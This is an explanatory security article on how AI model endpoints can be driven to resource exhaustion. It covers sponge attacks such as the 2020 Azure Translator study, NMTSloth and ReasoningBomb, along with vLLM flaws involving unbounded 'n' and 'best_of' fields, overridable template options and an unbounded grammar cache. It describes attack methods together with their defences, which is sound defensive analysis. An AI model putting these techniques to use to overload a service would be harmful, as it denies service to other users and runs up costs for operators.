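# Service design flaws that expose model endpoints to resource exhaustion: unbounded inputs, missing rate limits and open profiling endpoints

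## How a model endpoint spends memory and computing time

A model endpoint is a network address that answers requests by running an AI model. Chat websites, translation services and coding assistants send their users' text to such addresses. Each request uses some of the server's limited memory, processor time, disk space and network connections. Resource exhaustion means using up these resources until the service fails for other users. Requests can also use up the operator's money, since many operators rent hardware by the hour or pay another company for every piece of text its model reads or writes.

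A model endpoint can run out of resources sooner than an ordinary web server because a single request can require much more computation. Sending a stored web page takes a few thousandths of a second, while a long answer from a large language model can occupy part of an expensive graphics processor (GPU) for a minute or more, depending largely on what the user sent. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers and users found design flaws that let a few requests trigger far more work than they should have. These flaws affected commercial products such as Azure Translator and ChatGPT, and open-source software such as vLLM, a widely used server for language models.

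### One chat request from arrival to reply

When someone types a question into a chat program, the program sends it, together with the earlier conversation, in an HTTP request, the format browsers also use to ask for web pages. In many installations the request first passes through a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of the model server and filters, authenticates and limits requests. The model server then reads the bytes and parses them, turning a long string of text into objects that a program can handle. This uses one connection, some processor time and enough memory for the whole message, often several times its raw size once Python has built its objects. The client decides how many bytes to send, up to any limit the operator has set.

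Many model servers written in Python do this work on an event loop, a single thread that handles all connections in turn. This is efficient when every task is short, because most connections spend most of their time waiting for the network. But one long task blocks the rest. If parsing a message takes six seconds, the server can't read other requests or send other responses during that time.

The server then validates the request by checking that it names an available model, that numeric fields contain numbers, and that the settings make sense. This check takes very little computing time, but the settings it accepts determine how much memory and computing time the later stages can use. They include the maximum answer length and the number of alternative answers. If the server doesn't limit that number, a client can request a thousand answers to one prompt with a field only a few characters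 long.

The tokenizer, a program that runs on the ordinary processor, then cuts the text into tokens, fragments that range from a single character to a whole word. The time this takes grows with the length of the text, which the client chose. Pictures, sound and video need decoding instead, and the size of the upload is a poor guide to how much memory and time that takes. An image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels fills 300 megabytes of memory at three bytes a pixel, however small its compressed file. Most image formats state the dimensions near the start of the file, so a server can refuse such a picture if its code checks them before unpacking it. If the client sends a link instead of the picture, the server also has to open a connection and wait for the download.

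The request now joins a queue, where it takes up a little memory while it waits. The length of the wait depends on the requests from all clients, though one client can send most of them. Modern servers shorten the queue with continuous batching, in which the GPU works on a group of requests at once and requests can join or leave the group at every generation step. A short question therefore does not have to wait for a long answer to finish, but it does have to wait for free memory.

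Text generation has two phases. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt, and in decode it produces the output one token at a time. During prefill, a part of the model called attention relates the prompt's tokens to one another. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, reports that the computation for full attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Doubling the prompt's length therefore quadruples this work. The client sets the length, up to the maximum that the model or the operator allows. Prefill also fills the KV cache, the GPU memory that holds intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. The first piece of the answer can appear when prefill ends. The wait until then, including time in the queue, is called the time to first token.

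Decode then repeats one step for each token of the answer. Because of the cache, a step does not have to recompute the prompt, so the work per step grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far. Gu and colleagues note that moving data in and out of memory often takes more time than arithmetic. The phase ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a configured limit. Its length therefore depends on the prompt the client writes, the model's output, and any limit the operator sets.

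Finally, the server turns the tokens back into text and usually sends the text as it is generated, which keeps the connection open until the answer is complete. If the user closes the window halfway through, a well-built server stops generating, but one that doesn't detect the disconnection keeps using the GPU to generate an answer nobody will read.

### Sponge attacks and floods

In a sponge attack, an attacker sends inputs chosen to make a model or its server do far more work than normal inputs require. Researchers gave these inputs the name "sponge" in 2020, and their experiments included a commercial translation service. The extra work can occur in the model's own computation or in the server code around it.

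Gu and colleagues summarise a study of NMTSloth, a method that searches for tiny changes to a sentence that delay the marker ending a translation model's output. Changing a single character or token raised the response time on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153% across three public translation systems. High output limits made much of this slowdown possible. Of 1,455 public translation models that the researchers checked, 1,370 had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. An attack cannot extend the output past the operator's limit, so the larger slowdown figures in this literature partly reflect how the models were configured.

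A parser, tokenizer or image decoder in the server code can use up the memory before a request reaches the GPU. Flaws in this code have ordinary fixes, usually a size check before the code processes the input. The model's own use of memory and computing time is harder to predict because nobody can tell from a prompt how long the answer will be, so the operator has to stop the work at a fixed limit.

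A flood attack sends a very large number of ordinary requests, each using a normal amount of resources. Floods show up in request counts, and network operators have long countered them with filters, spare capacity and rate limits (ceilings on how many requests or tokens one client may use in a period). A sponge attack can stay under all of these because each request is designed to use a disproportionate amount of resources.

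Gu and colleagues use a narrower definition than the one above. For the main mechanism in their survey, the attacker's input must match a normal one in visible size and settings but cause much more internal work. This excludes floods, oversized inputs and questions that are simply hard. The strict test is useful for comparing experiments because it prevents an attack from seeming effective only because its prompt is long. But it would also exclude many failures in real servers, which often accept damaging requests that are plainly too big or ask for too much.

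### Three groups of flaws and their standard names

Unbounded inputs are the most direct flaw. The server accepts a request body, list, image or number without an upper limit, or it applies the limit only after doing the work. A single request may then be enough to exhaust the server's memory or computing time.

Without per-client limits, one client can use all of a service's capacity even if each of its requests is reasonable. A service needs both a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens a client may use over a period, and a concurrency limit, which caps the work a client may have in progress at once. If a client may send 60 requests a minute and each runs for ten minutes, it can have 600 in progress without exceeding its rate limit.

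A profiling endpoint is an address that makes a running program record its own memory or processor use for developers, and it has little to do with AI. Recording takes processor time, and the recordings can fill a disk. This becomes a problem when anyone who can reach the server can use the address, often because the software switches it on by default.

Security databases file such flaws under the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of recurring software mistakes maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The broadest entry, MITRE's *CWE-400* ("Uncontrolled Resource Consumption"), covers any product that fails to control how it allocates and holds a limited resource. CVELogic's *CWE-400*, a copy of the entry, adds a list of 3,092 known flaws and names AI as a technology in which the weakness occurs often. MITRE discourages people from classifying real flaws under this number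 because, according to the explanation reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-400 Detail*, reporters confuse the weakness with its effect. They see a server run out of memory and record CWE-400, when they should look for the specific mistake that let it happen.

The more exact name is usually "Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling", MITRE's *CWE-770*, which MITRE does allow for real flaws. It covers products that reserve resources on someone's behalf without restricting their size or number, which describes both an unbounded input and a missing per-client limit. Y-Security's *CWE-770* shows it as a subtype of CWE-400 and attributes it to an omission in architecture and design rather than a faulty line of code. GCVE's *CWE-770 Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling* accordingly says that designers should state the smallest and largest load they expect, decide what happens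 at the limit, and set per-user limits that an administrator can change. Sponge attacks also fit GCVE's *CWE-405 Asymmetric Resource Consumption (Amplification)*, which covers products that an adversary can push into excessive work without doing equivalent work.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes the risk that arises when an application built on a language model lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (an inference is one run of the model). The recommended measures include input size limits, rate limits and quotas, timeouts, and a cap on queued actions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps the entry to CWE-400 and to CWE-834 (excessive iteration), which fits cases where the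 model's answer does not end.

OWASP's label only partly matches the flaws above. The 2025 entry also covers copying a model through masses of queries, during which the service may keep running normally. A profiling page that fills a disk fits the definition poorly because it involves no inference. In the CWE catalogue, CWE-489, for debugging code still active in a released product, and CWE-306, for a critical function that anyone can call without logging in, are closer matches.

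OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list at the start of August 2026, in which Unbounded Consumption rose to sixth place from tenth in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs the problem demands; the definition it gives is close to the old one. The security company Invicti lists the entry as LLM06:2026 and describes a new emphasis on cost asymmetry and on models that reason at length before answering. The higher rank is weak evidence of more attacks, because the order reflects practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the risk in first place would not have made the list if raw incident counts had decided the order.

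### Where a limit has to sit

A limit saves work only if the server applies it before doing that work. For example, a service might compare a question with every document a user uploads and return the ten best matches. Returning only ten keeps the reply short, but a user who uploads 50,000 documents still makes the server compare all 50,000. If the server instead counts the uploads first and refuses more than 200, no request can require more than 200 comparisons.

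Gu and colleagues call the limit of 200 an admission cap. It applies before an expensive step and so bounds that step's work. The limit of ten results is an emission cap, which restricts a step's output but may leave its work unbounded. It still protects the next stage, which receives only ten items.

Each output token takes one decode step, so a maximum answer length limits both the output and the work in decode. It doesn't limit the work in prefill. A client that asks for a one-token answer to a 100,000-token prompt still makes the model process the whole prompt.

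The best measurements come from computer vision, where confusion between the two caps has affected published results. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates, a step that takes more computation as the number of boxes grows. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose tests the survey reviews, lowered a detector's maximum number of results from 300 to 10, and four attacks then produced 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. But the software applied this maximum after removing the duplicates, so the test cannot show that removing them took less computation, as Gu and colleagues point out.

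Admission caps did better in TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next. Capping the number of objects entering each matching stage cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds a frame. With a different tracker, a step that ran before the caps still took about 10.85 of 10.94 seconds, because a cap protects only the stages after it. The survey found no comparable measurement of an admission cap on a language-model server under a published attack, so the argument for caps there relies on reasoning and on experience with particular bugs.

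The reasoning for caps is still fairly strong, because the obvious alternative, detecting malicious requests and rejecting them, has worked poorly. Prompts from ReasoningBomb, an attack that draws reasoning models into very long chains of thought, got past three kinds of detector between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. A cap does not require distinguishing an attacker from a user with a hard question, but because it applies to both, some legitimate long documents are refused and some good answers are cut off. Timeouts limit elapsed time directly but have the same drawback, since they can leave a legitimate user with a partial result or none.

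Limits across clients involve a similar trade-off. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends a limit for each client and another for all clients combined, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. In one experiment in the survey, a shared limit on anonymous traffic cut the slowest one percent of normal users' waits from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during such an attack, but the share of legitimate anonymous requests rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.

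### When one slow stage slows the whole service

A stage that becomes a hundred times slower does not make the answer a hundred times slower. Suppose a request normally takes a time T, and one stage accounts for a fraction f of it. If an attack slows that stage by a factor A, the stage now takes A × f × T, while the rest still takes (1 − f) × T. Adding the two and dividing by T gives the formula in Gu and colleagues for the slowdown from end to end:

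A_e2e = 1 + f(A − 1)

If tokenization takes 5% of a request's time (f = 0.05) and an attack makes it take 100 times as long (A = 100), the whole request takes 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 times as long. For example, a 2-second request normally spends 0.1 seconds on tokenization. The attack stretches that to 10 seconds, the other 1.9 seconds don't change, and the user waits 11.9 seconds.

By the same formula, a request misses its deadline D when the stage's slowdown exceeds 1 + (D/T − 1)/f. If the chat program gives up after 8 seconds, four times the normal duration, tokenization must slow down by a factor of more than 61 before anyone sees an error. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 on average and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.4. That dilution corresponds to a stage that takes about 6% of the normal running time.

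The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes, which is reasonable for a single request on an idle machine. On a shared server, it can badly understate the harm, which falls mostly on users other than the sender. If the 10 seconds of tokenization in the example run on the event loop, every other user also waits up to 10 seconds, even those with tiny requests.

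Queues magnify small overloads in the same way. GateDrain, an attack in the survey, targets systems in which a device handles easy images itself and passes doubtful ones to a shared model in the cloud. Slightly altered images raised the share passed on from 46.3% to 99.9%, which increased the cloud model's work to 2.16 times its usual level without any additional requests from the attacker. Because the service was already running near capacity, the slowest 1% of waits among normal users became 2.26 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how the requests were spaced. For shared services, Gu and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how long other users wait and how many useful answers the service still completes, which most published studies of attacks don't report.

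## Azure Translator in 2020: short texts that passed the size limit

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced sponge attacks in *Sponge Examples*, which tested whether two inputs of the same size could take a model very different amounts of time and energy to process. They found large differences in translation models on their own machines, and then tried Azure Translator, a service that Microsoft sells to businesses and software developers. They did not measure how long other users waited either.

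The service accepted up to 10,000 characters per request. The researchers fixed their texts at 50 characters, so a check on input size would not have rejected them. They paid for every call and sent only well-formed requests.

### A search guided by response time

The researchers knew nothing about the model behind the service, so they used a genetic algorithm that needed only response times. The program starts with a pool of random texts, sends each one to the service and records how long the answer takes. It keeps the tenth of the texts that took longest, joins pieces of them to make new texts, adds some random changes and repeats the process.

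Each pool held 500 texts and each search ran for 50 rounds, so each search took about 25,000 queries. The researchers ran the search four times in a row and sent about 200,000 queries including their other tests. To limit the burden on Microsoft, they sent one text at a time, when it was night at the data centre.

All four searches found texts that took several seconds to translate. The slowest took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times the 1-millisecond average that the researchers reported for ordinary text. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. Azure gave its answers confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter for low confidence would not have blocked them.

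The researchers told Microsoft about the problem and sent its Azure team a draft of the paper. They then worked with Microsoft to get sponge examples added to MITRE's framework of attacks on AI systems.

### Why 50 characters can cost so much

A character limit restricts the length of the input, but the model works on tokens. A tokenizer has a dictionary of common fragments, so a familiar word often becomes a single token while an unfamiliar one breaks into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 characters and becomes 4 tokens. With one wrong letter, it still has 16 characters but becomes 7 tokens. A 16-character string of alternating letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens, because no multi-character fragment in the dictionary matches any part of it.

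The extra input tokens probably explain only a small part of the 6 seconds. Fifty ordinary characters make at most about 50 tokens, which a translation model can process quickly. The length of the output matters more, because a normal translation of such a short text takes perhaps one or two dozen decode steps, while one thousands of characters long takes hundreds.

The researchers also compared random strings with texts found by the search, using models on their own hardware. Across four translation tasks, processing random strings took between 1.4 and 2.8 times as much GPU energy as processing ordinary sentences of the same size. The texts found by the search took 4.3 times as much on an English–French task and between 26 and 31 times as much on the other three. In these tests the search had access to the models' internals, which it didn't have with Azure.

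### How far the evidence goes

The 6-second delay is better supported than the 6,000-fold slowdown, which depends on the 1-millisecond baseline. A reply to a customer in the Microsoft support forum thread *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services* (Martin, 2020) gave the typical response time for a short request as 150 to 300 milliseconds. Six seconds is 20 to 40 times as long. Microsoft still gave the same range in 2026 for texts of up to 100 characters.

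The researchers' own results also cast doubt on the 1-millisecond figure, because their GPU took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds to translate ordinary sentences. Azure may have answered the ordinary texts from a cache of earlier results, or the timing may have left out part of the work. A slowdown of 20 to 40 times would fit the laboratory results much better, since the sponge texts took 23 to 26 times as much GPU time as ordinary ones on three of the four tasks. Shumailov and colleagues also suggested that Azure's energy use had risen by a factor in the thousands, but they could not measure it, and the estimate depends on the same 1-millisecond baseline.

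Caching probably affected the search as well. Texts that had been slow in one round were often translated almost at once in a later round, and the maximum delay rose and fell in a way the researchers never saw on their own machines. They suspected that Azure was storing answers but had no way to check. If they were right, an attacker could not simply keep resending one slow text.

An outside observer also cannot separate computing time from time spent in a queue. Repeating the search four times makes a temporary slowdown a less likely explanation, and the very long translations suggest real computation. But the 6 seconds is the slowest result from many thousands of attempts, so it is a poor guide to how long the average text in the final pool took.

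The experiment showed that a commercial service accepted tiny inputs that took seconds to process, and that outsiders could find them by measuring response times alone. It provides no evidence of harm to other customers, and with only one request in progress at a time, it could hardly have produced any on a service of Azure's size. Even many such requests might do less damage than the delays suggest, since later tests found that long outputs alone barely delay other users when a server uses continuous batching.

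### Whether rate limits would have helped

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the usual rate limits are not enough to protect a model, because an attacker can make each request use more computing time without sending more requests. They didn't test this against a rate limit, and their threat model assumed there was none. But arithmetic supports their conclusion for limits that count requests. Suppose a client may send 60 requests a minute and each normally takes 0.2 seconds of computing time. The client can then use 12 seconds of it per minute. If each request takes 6 seconds instead, the same limit allows 360 seconds per minute, enough to keep six machines busy if each handles one request at a time.

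Counting characters does not help much either. In 2020, a customer could have sent 10,000 characters as one long document or as 200 texts of 50 characters. At 6 seconds each, the short texts would take 20 minutes to process. In 2026, Microsoft still sets its limits in characters per hour, from 2 million on the free tier to 200 million on the largest, and does not limit concurrent requests. It also charges by the number of characters submitted, so a customer pays the same for a 50-character text whether the translation is a sentence or several pages long.

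A concurrency limit would work better. If the client in the example can run only two requests at a time, it can use at most 120 seconds of computing time per minute, however slow each request is. An operator could also deduct output tokens or computing time from each client's quota after a request finishes.

A rate limit also slows the search for sponge texts more than the claim implies. At 60 requests a minute, one run of 25,000 queries would take about seven hours, however fast the service could answer them. An attacker could search on a private copy of some other model, but the results carried over poorly in the researchers' tests. Texts that took 43 times as long as normal on the model used for the search took only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long on three other translation models. So a rate limit can make strong sponge texts harder to find, even though it does little to contain them once they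 are found.

The 2020 delays do not measure the present service. Microsoft says that since June 2026 customers have been able to choose between a conventional translation model and a large language model for each request.

### A cut-off based on normal inputs

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed running ordinary inputs through the model before release, measuring how much time or energy they use, and setting a threshold from the results. The server would stop any request that exceeds the threshold and return an error. But in slides for a 2021 conference talk, they said it was not clear how to defend systems against these attacks.

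The cut-off limits the computing time of each request, which a limit on the number of requests does not do. Combining a limit of 60 requests a minute with a 1-second cut-off caps computing time at 60 seconds per minute. The server still wastes the work it does before stopping a request, and an attacker can aim just below the threshold. On the English–French task, the average sponge text used 4.3 times the normal energy, so a cut-off at five times the normal level would have let it finish. On the other three tasks, the same cut-off would have stopped texts that used 26 to 31 times the normal energy.

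Azure already had a time limit. According to the forum reply from August 2020, a customer would receive a translation or a timeout message within 13 seconds. The slowest sponge texts finished in less than half that time. The limit had to allow for long documents, so it was far too generous for a 50-character text. It is also unclear whether the timeout stopped the computation or only ended the wait for an answer.

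A useful threshold therefore has to depend on the length of the input, and even then it will refuse some honest users. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Song et al., 2022) compared the lengths of sentences and their translations in a large collection of United Nations documents. From Chinese to Russian, the median translation was 2.25 times as long as the original, but one in ten was at least 5 times as long, and the highest ratio was 13.75. A server that stopped at 5 times the input length would cut off about a tenth of these ordinary translations. From French to English, no translation was more than 3 times as long, so the same rule would cut off none. Text about chemistry, or with product codes or many typing mistakes, would also come closer to a threshold set on clean prose, because it breaks into more tokens.

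A threshold in seconds also may not suit every server. Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. An operator who sets the threshold by measuring normal inputs on the faster machine could refuse ordinary requests on the slower one. Counting output tokens avoids this problem, since a translation has the same number of tokens on any machine.

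### The output limits that operators actually set

Chen and colleagues found the loose output limits mentioned earlier on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the 1,455 public translation models they counted, 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens. None of the configuration files they collected set a time limit, which they attribute mainly to differences between machines.

Real translations are much shorter. In the United Nations documents, the median English translation of a French sentence had a length of 24, and the longest had a length of 97. For Chinese to Russian, the median was 42 and the longest was 180. A model with a limit of 512 tokens can therefore run for 12 to 21 times as many steps as a typical sentence needs. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single letter to a German sentence raised the translation time on a model with the same limit from 0.876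 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of about 23.

So the worst case for these models is bad but finite, and the operator determines it by setting the token limit. Results from the three models that Chen and colleagues attacked suggest how much that limit matters. The slowdown of 3,153% mentioned earlier came from the model with a limit of 512 tokens. For the two models with a limit of 200, the largest average slowdowns from a single change were 352% and about 85%. The models also differed in design and training, so these differences can't be attributed to the limit alone.

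Chen and colleagues rejected lower limits as impractical because a limit of 42 tokens would cut off at least half of the Chinese–Russian translations. That is a good argument against 42, but a limit of 200 would have left every sentence in their published table intact while removing about 60% of the steps available to an attacker. A service that translates whole paragraphs at once would need a higher limit, or could split the text into sentences and limit each one.

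They preferred a detector, a small program that examines the model's internal representation of the input and rejects suspicious texts before decoding begins. It classified between 87% and almost 100% of test inputs correctly and added less than 1% to the normal amount of computation. But they trained and tested it on texts from the same attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who uses another method or knows about the detector, whereas an output limit works against both.

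A low output limit is harder to justify for models that do more than translate. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to 20,543 configuration files for models that generate many kinds of text. It found an output limit in 14,266 files and, again, no time limit in any. The limits ranged from 8 to 16,896 tokens. When a file set no limit, Hugging Face's software defaulted to 20 tokens, which is too few for most uses, so developers have to raise it to get useful answers. A model that writes programs or essays may need thousands of tokens for a legitimate request. Input length is little help in setting the limit for such a model, since a one-line question can need a very long answer.

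## vLLM request fields that had no upper limit

Organisations install vLLM on their own GPUs to run language models. Its code is open, so anyone can trace its flaws to particular lines, whereas nobody outside Microsoft could see why a short text kept Azure Translator busy for 6 seconds. The software company Red Hat includes vLLM in a commercial product and explains how to configure it in *vLLM server arguments*.

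vLLM's server copies the request format of OpenAI's commercial service, so a program written for OpenAI's models can switch to a vLLM server with few changes. Requests in this format are JSON, a text made of named fields. One field holds the conversation and others hold settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. Three flaws in these fields show different ways of missing a limit. A single large number could crash the server, free-form options could make it do slow work on the event loop, and a long series of small requests could fill its memory.

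### One number that multiplied a request

The field n sets how many alternative answers the model writes to one prompt. Most chat programs leave it at 1, while researchers raise it to compare answers. OSV's *vLLM*, a 3 April 2026 entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reports that when a client set n to an enormous value, the server stopped responding to everyone and then ran out of memory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-34756 in the international register of known flaws.

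Three layers of code handled n in sequence, and none of them set a maximum. The first, a format check, required n to be a whole number and gave it a default of 1. Pydantic, the library vLLM uses for this check, lets developers set a maximum value, but vLLM's developers had not set one, so a nine-digit number would pass.

The server then converted the request into an internal object, SamplingParams, which holds the settings for generating text. The code that builds this object rejected any n below 1 but set no upper limit.

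Finally, the engine split the request into n separate ones, because each answer needs its own entry in the queue. A loop copied the request, gave each copy its own identifier and settings, and passed it on for processing. The copying ran on the event loop, where Python can switch to another task only at certain points, and only if the current task has to wait for something, such as data from the network. OSV describes the copying as synchronous, meaning that no other task could run until it finished.

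According to OSV, the copies filled memory at gigabytes per second until the operating system killed the vLLM process. The entry doesn't give the hardware or the value of n behind this figure, but it is plausible, since ten million copies of 2 kilobytes each would take 20 gigabytes.

vLLM did have a limit further along. Its scheduler restricts how many answers the GPU works on at once and makes the others wait. This protects the GPU from overload, but it could not protect the memory of the host machine, because the copies used that up before the request reached the scheduler's queue.

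Health checks failed for the same reason as ordinary requests. A health check is a request that management software such as Kubernetes sends every few seconds to check that a server still works. Answering it takes almost no computing, but the event loop has to read it and send the reply, so it waits behind the copying. After several missed replies, Kubernetes normally restarts the program. A value of n too small to exhaust the memory could therefore still cause a restart if the copying lasted longer than the health checks allowed. A restart cuts off every answer in progress, and the server then has to load the model again. vLLM's *Environment Variables* lists a default limit of ten minutes for the engine to become ready.

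### What a ceiling of 16,384 still allows

In *fix(security): Add VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES environment variable and enforce limit*, jperezdealgaba (2026), a developer at Red Hat, proposed a maximum for n that operators can change. vLLM's maintainers accepted the fix on 27 March 2026, a week before OSV published its entry, and first released it in version 0.19.0.

The new check is in SamplingParams, next to the old check for the minimum. If n is too high, the server returns an error and never starts copying, so this is an admission cap. This is a sensible place for the check because chat and text-completion requests have separate format checks but both become SamplingParams, so one check covers both.

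The default maximum is 16,384. vLLM's *Security*, the project's security guide, suggests that operators of public servers consider a value such as 64 or 128. At 2 kilobytes each, 16,384 copies take about 33 megabytes, so even the default should prevent the memory crash. It does much less to limit the work that the model has to do afterwards. Suppose that each answer runs to 1,000 tokens and that the server can produce 5,000 tokens per second for all its users together:

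| Maximum n | Output tokens from one request | Time at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64,000 | 13 seconds |
| 128 | 128,000 | 26 seconds |
| 16,384 | 16,384,000 | 55 minutes |

With the default, one request can use almost an hour of the server's full capacity. Continuous batching reduces the delay for other users only if the scheduler admits new requests while the large one is running. In a first-come, first-served queue, the next user could wait for most of that hour. A rate limit that counts requests would count all of this work as one request.

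Along with the lower values, an operator needs a limit on tokens or on work in progress. The server in the example can produce 300,000 tokens per minute, and a client that sends three requests a minute with n at 128 asks for more than that.

vLLM's high default limit is hard to justify by compatibility with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows at most 128 answers per request, so a program written for that service can't need more, yet vLLM's default is 128 times as high. OpenAI also charges for the tokens in every answer, while an operator who runs vLLM privately usually charges nothing.

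The developer's proposal doesn't explain the choice of 16,384. In *fix(security): add VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES env var and enforce limit*, jperezde described one of its tests as confirming a default of 64, but the test checks for 16,384. Perhaps the developer began with 64 and raised it later. Researchers also use vLLM as a Python library on their own machines, without a network server, and some want thousands of answers to one prompt. Their programs use SamplingParams too, so a default of 64 there would have broken some of them.

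If that was the reason, vLLM could have set two limits, a high one for the library and a low one for requests over the network. Because it has only one, operators of public servers have to find and follow the advice in the security guide. vLLM's *Security* for release 0.26.0 still lists 16,384 as the default.

Even a well-chosen maximum for n limits only one of the factors that determine how many tokens a request can generate. With n at 64 and answers of 10,000 tokens, a request can generate 640,000 tokens, five times as many as 128 answers of 1,000 tokens. The format for text completions also accepts a list of prompts, as Microsoft documents for its own version of the interface, and n applies to each prompt. The check that vLLM added covers only n. An operator can limit the total in a reverse proxy by multiplying the number of prompts, n and the maximum answer length, and refusing requests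 whose product is too large. The security guide recommends checking request bodies at the proxy but doesn't mention this calculation.

### Whether "best_of" was the same mistake

A year and a half earlier, Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8939* described a flaw in a similar field, best_of, which makes the server generate several answers and return the best one. Microsoft's documentation defines the best answer as the one with the highest log probability per token. A client that asks for the best of 1,000 answers receives one, but the server has to generate all 1,000, so limiting the number of answers returned would not reduce the computation.

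The best_of and n fields had the same design flaw, which let the client multiply the work of a request by a number it chose, with no effective maximum. However, Red Hat attributes the best_of problem to the server handling timeouts and resource exhaustion badly when the value is large, and doesn't mention a missing maximum. OSV's *Vllm* (2024) accordingly lists the flaw under CWE-400, a broad category that MITRE discourages using. The entry for n has the more exact CWE-770.

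The difference matters for the repair because a timeout only stops the work partway, while a maximum rejects the request at the start. Someone who read in 2024 that the problem was a timeout also had little reason to check other fields. If the problem had been described as "no maximum on a field that multiplies work", they would have known to check n. OSV lists n as unbounded in every release from 0.1.0 to 0.18.1.

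The symptoms may have had different causes. Red Hat reports long processing times and an unresponsive server, but not memory filling up with copied requests. The loop that copied requests for n belongs to V1, a newer engine than the one in early releases. The records for best_of include no code, so they don't show whether that field overloaded the server at the same point.

The sources also disagree on whether a fix exists. GitLab's *vLLM Denial of Service via the best_of parameter* (2024) lists all versions up to 0.5.0.post1 as affected and, as of May 2026, still says there is no solution. OSV lists 0.5.0.post1 as the first fixed version, but it generated that entry automatically from the CVE record, so the version number is weak evidence that anyone changed the code. Red Hat offered no workaround that met its standards.

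### Template options that switched on slow work

CVE-2025-62426 (GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p on GitHub) came from a field whose contents looked harmless, so the risk was harder to spot than a large number would be.

Before a language model can read a conversation, the server has to turn the list of messages into one text, with markers that show who wrote each part. It does this with a chat template that comes with the model. Some templates have options, for example to switch the model's reasoning on or off. Since the options differ between models, vLLM lets clients enter any names and values in a field called `chat_template_kwargs`.

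OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2026) explains that vLLM passed these options straight to the internal function that applies the template, without checking their names. (DoS stands for denial of service, the failure of a service for its users.) If a client's option had the same name as one of the function's own settings, the client's value replaced the server's, because Python treats both as named arguments.

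One of the internal settings controls whether the function also tokenizes the finished text. It was off by default because tokenization is not expected at this stage, but a client could turn it on. The function then tokenized the whole conversation on the event loop, and a large enough conversation blocked all other requests until tokenization finished.

A limit on the prompt's length in tokens can't prevent this, because the server has to tokenize the text before it can count the tokens. Only a limit on bytes or characters could take effect before tokenization. It would shorten the delay but not remove its cause, since the work would still run on the wrong thread.

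OSV's entry suggests two fixes. vLLM could permanently turn the setting off, as nothing in the program seemed to need it. Or it could keep the client's options separate, compare them with the options the template uses, and pass on only those that match. OSV considers the second approach better, with good reason, because it also covers settings that nobody has yet thought to misuse. Version 0.11.1 contains a fix.

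A related flaw in the same free-form field supports the broader approach. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes how clients could use the field to replace the chat template. Templates are small programs, so a hostile one could use up processor time or memory. The fix for this flaw has a lower number in vLLM's list of code changes than the fix for the tokenization setting, which suggests that the developers fixed the template problem first and returned to the field later.

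Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62426* rates the tokenization flaw as moderate. An attacker needs access to the server and has to send a large text, and the disruption ends when the request completes. That assessment is reasonable for a single request, but an attacker can send another immediately afterwards. The severity depends largely on how much text a particular server accepts. The published descriptions give no figure for that, and neither Red Hat nor OSV gives a measured delay.

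### A cache that kept every output schema

The grammar cache flaw, GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9, could be exploited without any unusual request, unlike the earlier cases, where an operator could in principle have spotted one.

Programs that use a language model often need answers in a fixed form, such as a product name followed by a price. The client can describe this form in a schema and send it with the prompt. The server compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which tokens may come next. Compiling takes time, so it makes sense to keep the result for other requests with the same schema.

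vLLM leaves this work to XGrammar, a separate library, by default. XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in memory and never discarded any. As OSV's *xgrammar Vulnerable to Denial of Service (DoS) by abusing unbounded cache* (2025) describes, a client could send many small requests, each with a new schema, until the host's memory was full. GitLab's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025) adds that the cache was a required part of the library. An operator therefore could not simply switch it off.

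Limits on single requests don't prevent this, because each prompt can be short, each schema small and each answer only a few tokens long. Timeouts and concurrency limits don't help either, because the requests finish quickly and the client can send them one at a time. The memory stays occupied after each request ends, so the damage adds up, whereas the delay from the template flaw disappears.

A rate limit only delays the failure. According to an estimate in vLLM's documentation, 512 megabytes hold about 1,000 compiled schemas, or roughly half a megabyte each. A server with 64 gigabytes of free memory would hold about 125,000 of them. A single client sending 60 requests a minute, each with a new schema, would fill that memory in about 35 hours. A customer could also cause the failure by accident, for instance with a program that writes the current date or an order number into every schema.

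Choosing a different library did not always protect the server. In V0, vLLM's older engine, a client could override the operator's default library and select XGrammar for its own request, just as clients could override the operator's setting for the template options. The newer engine, V1, removed this choice.

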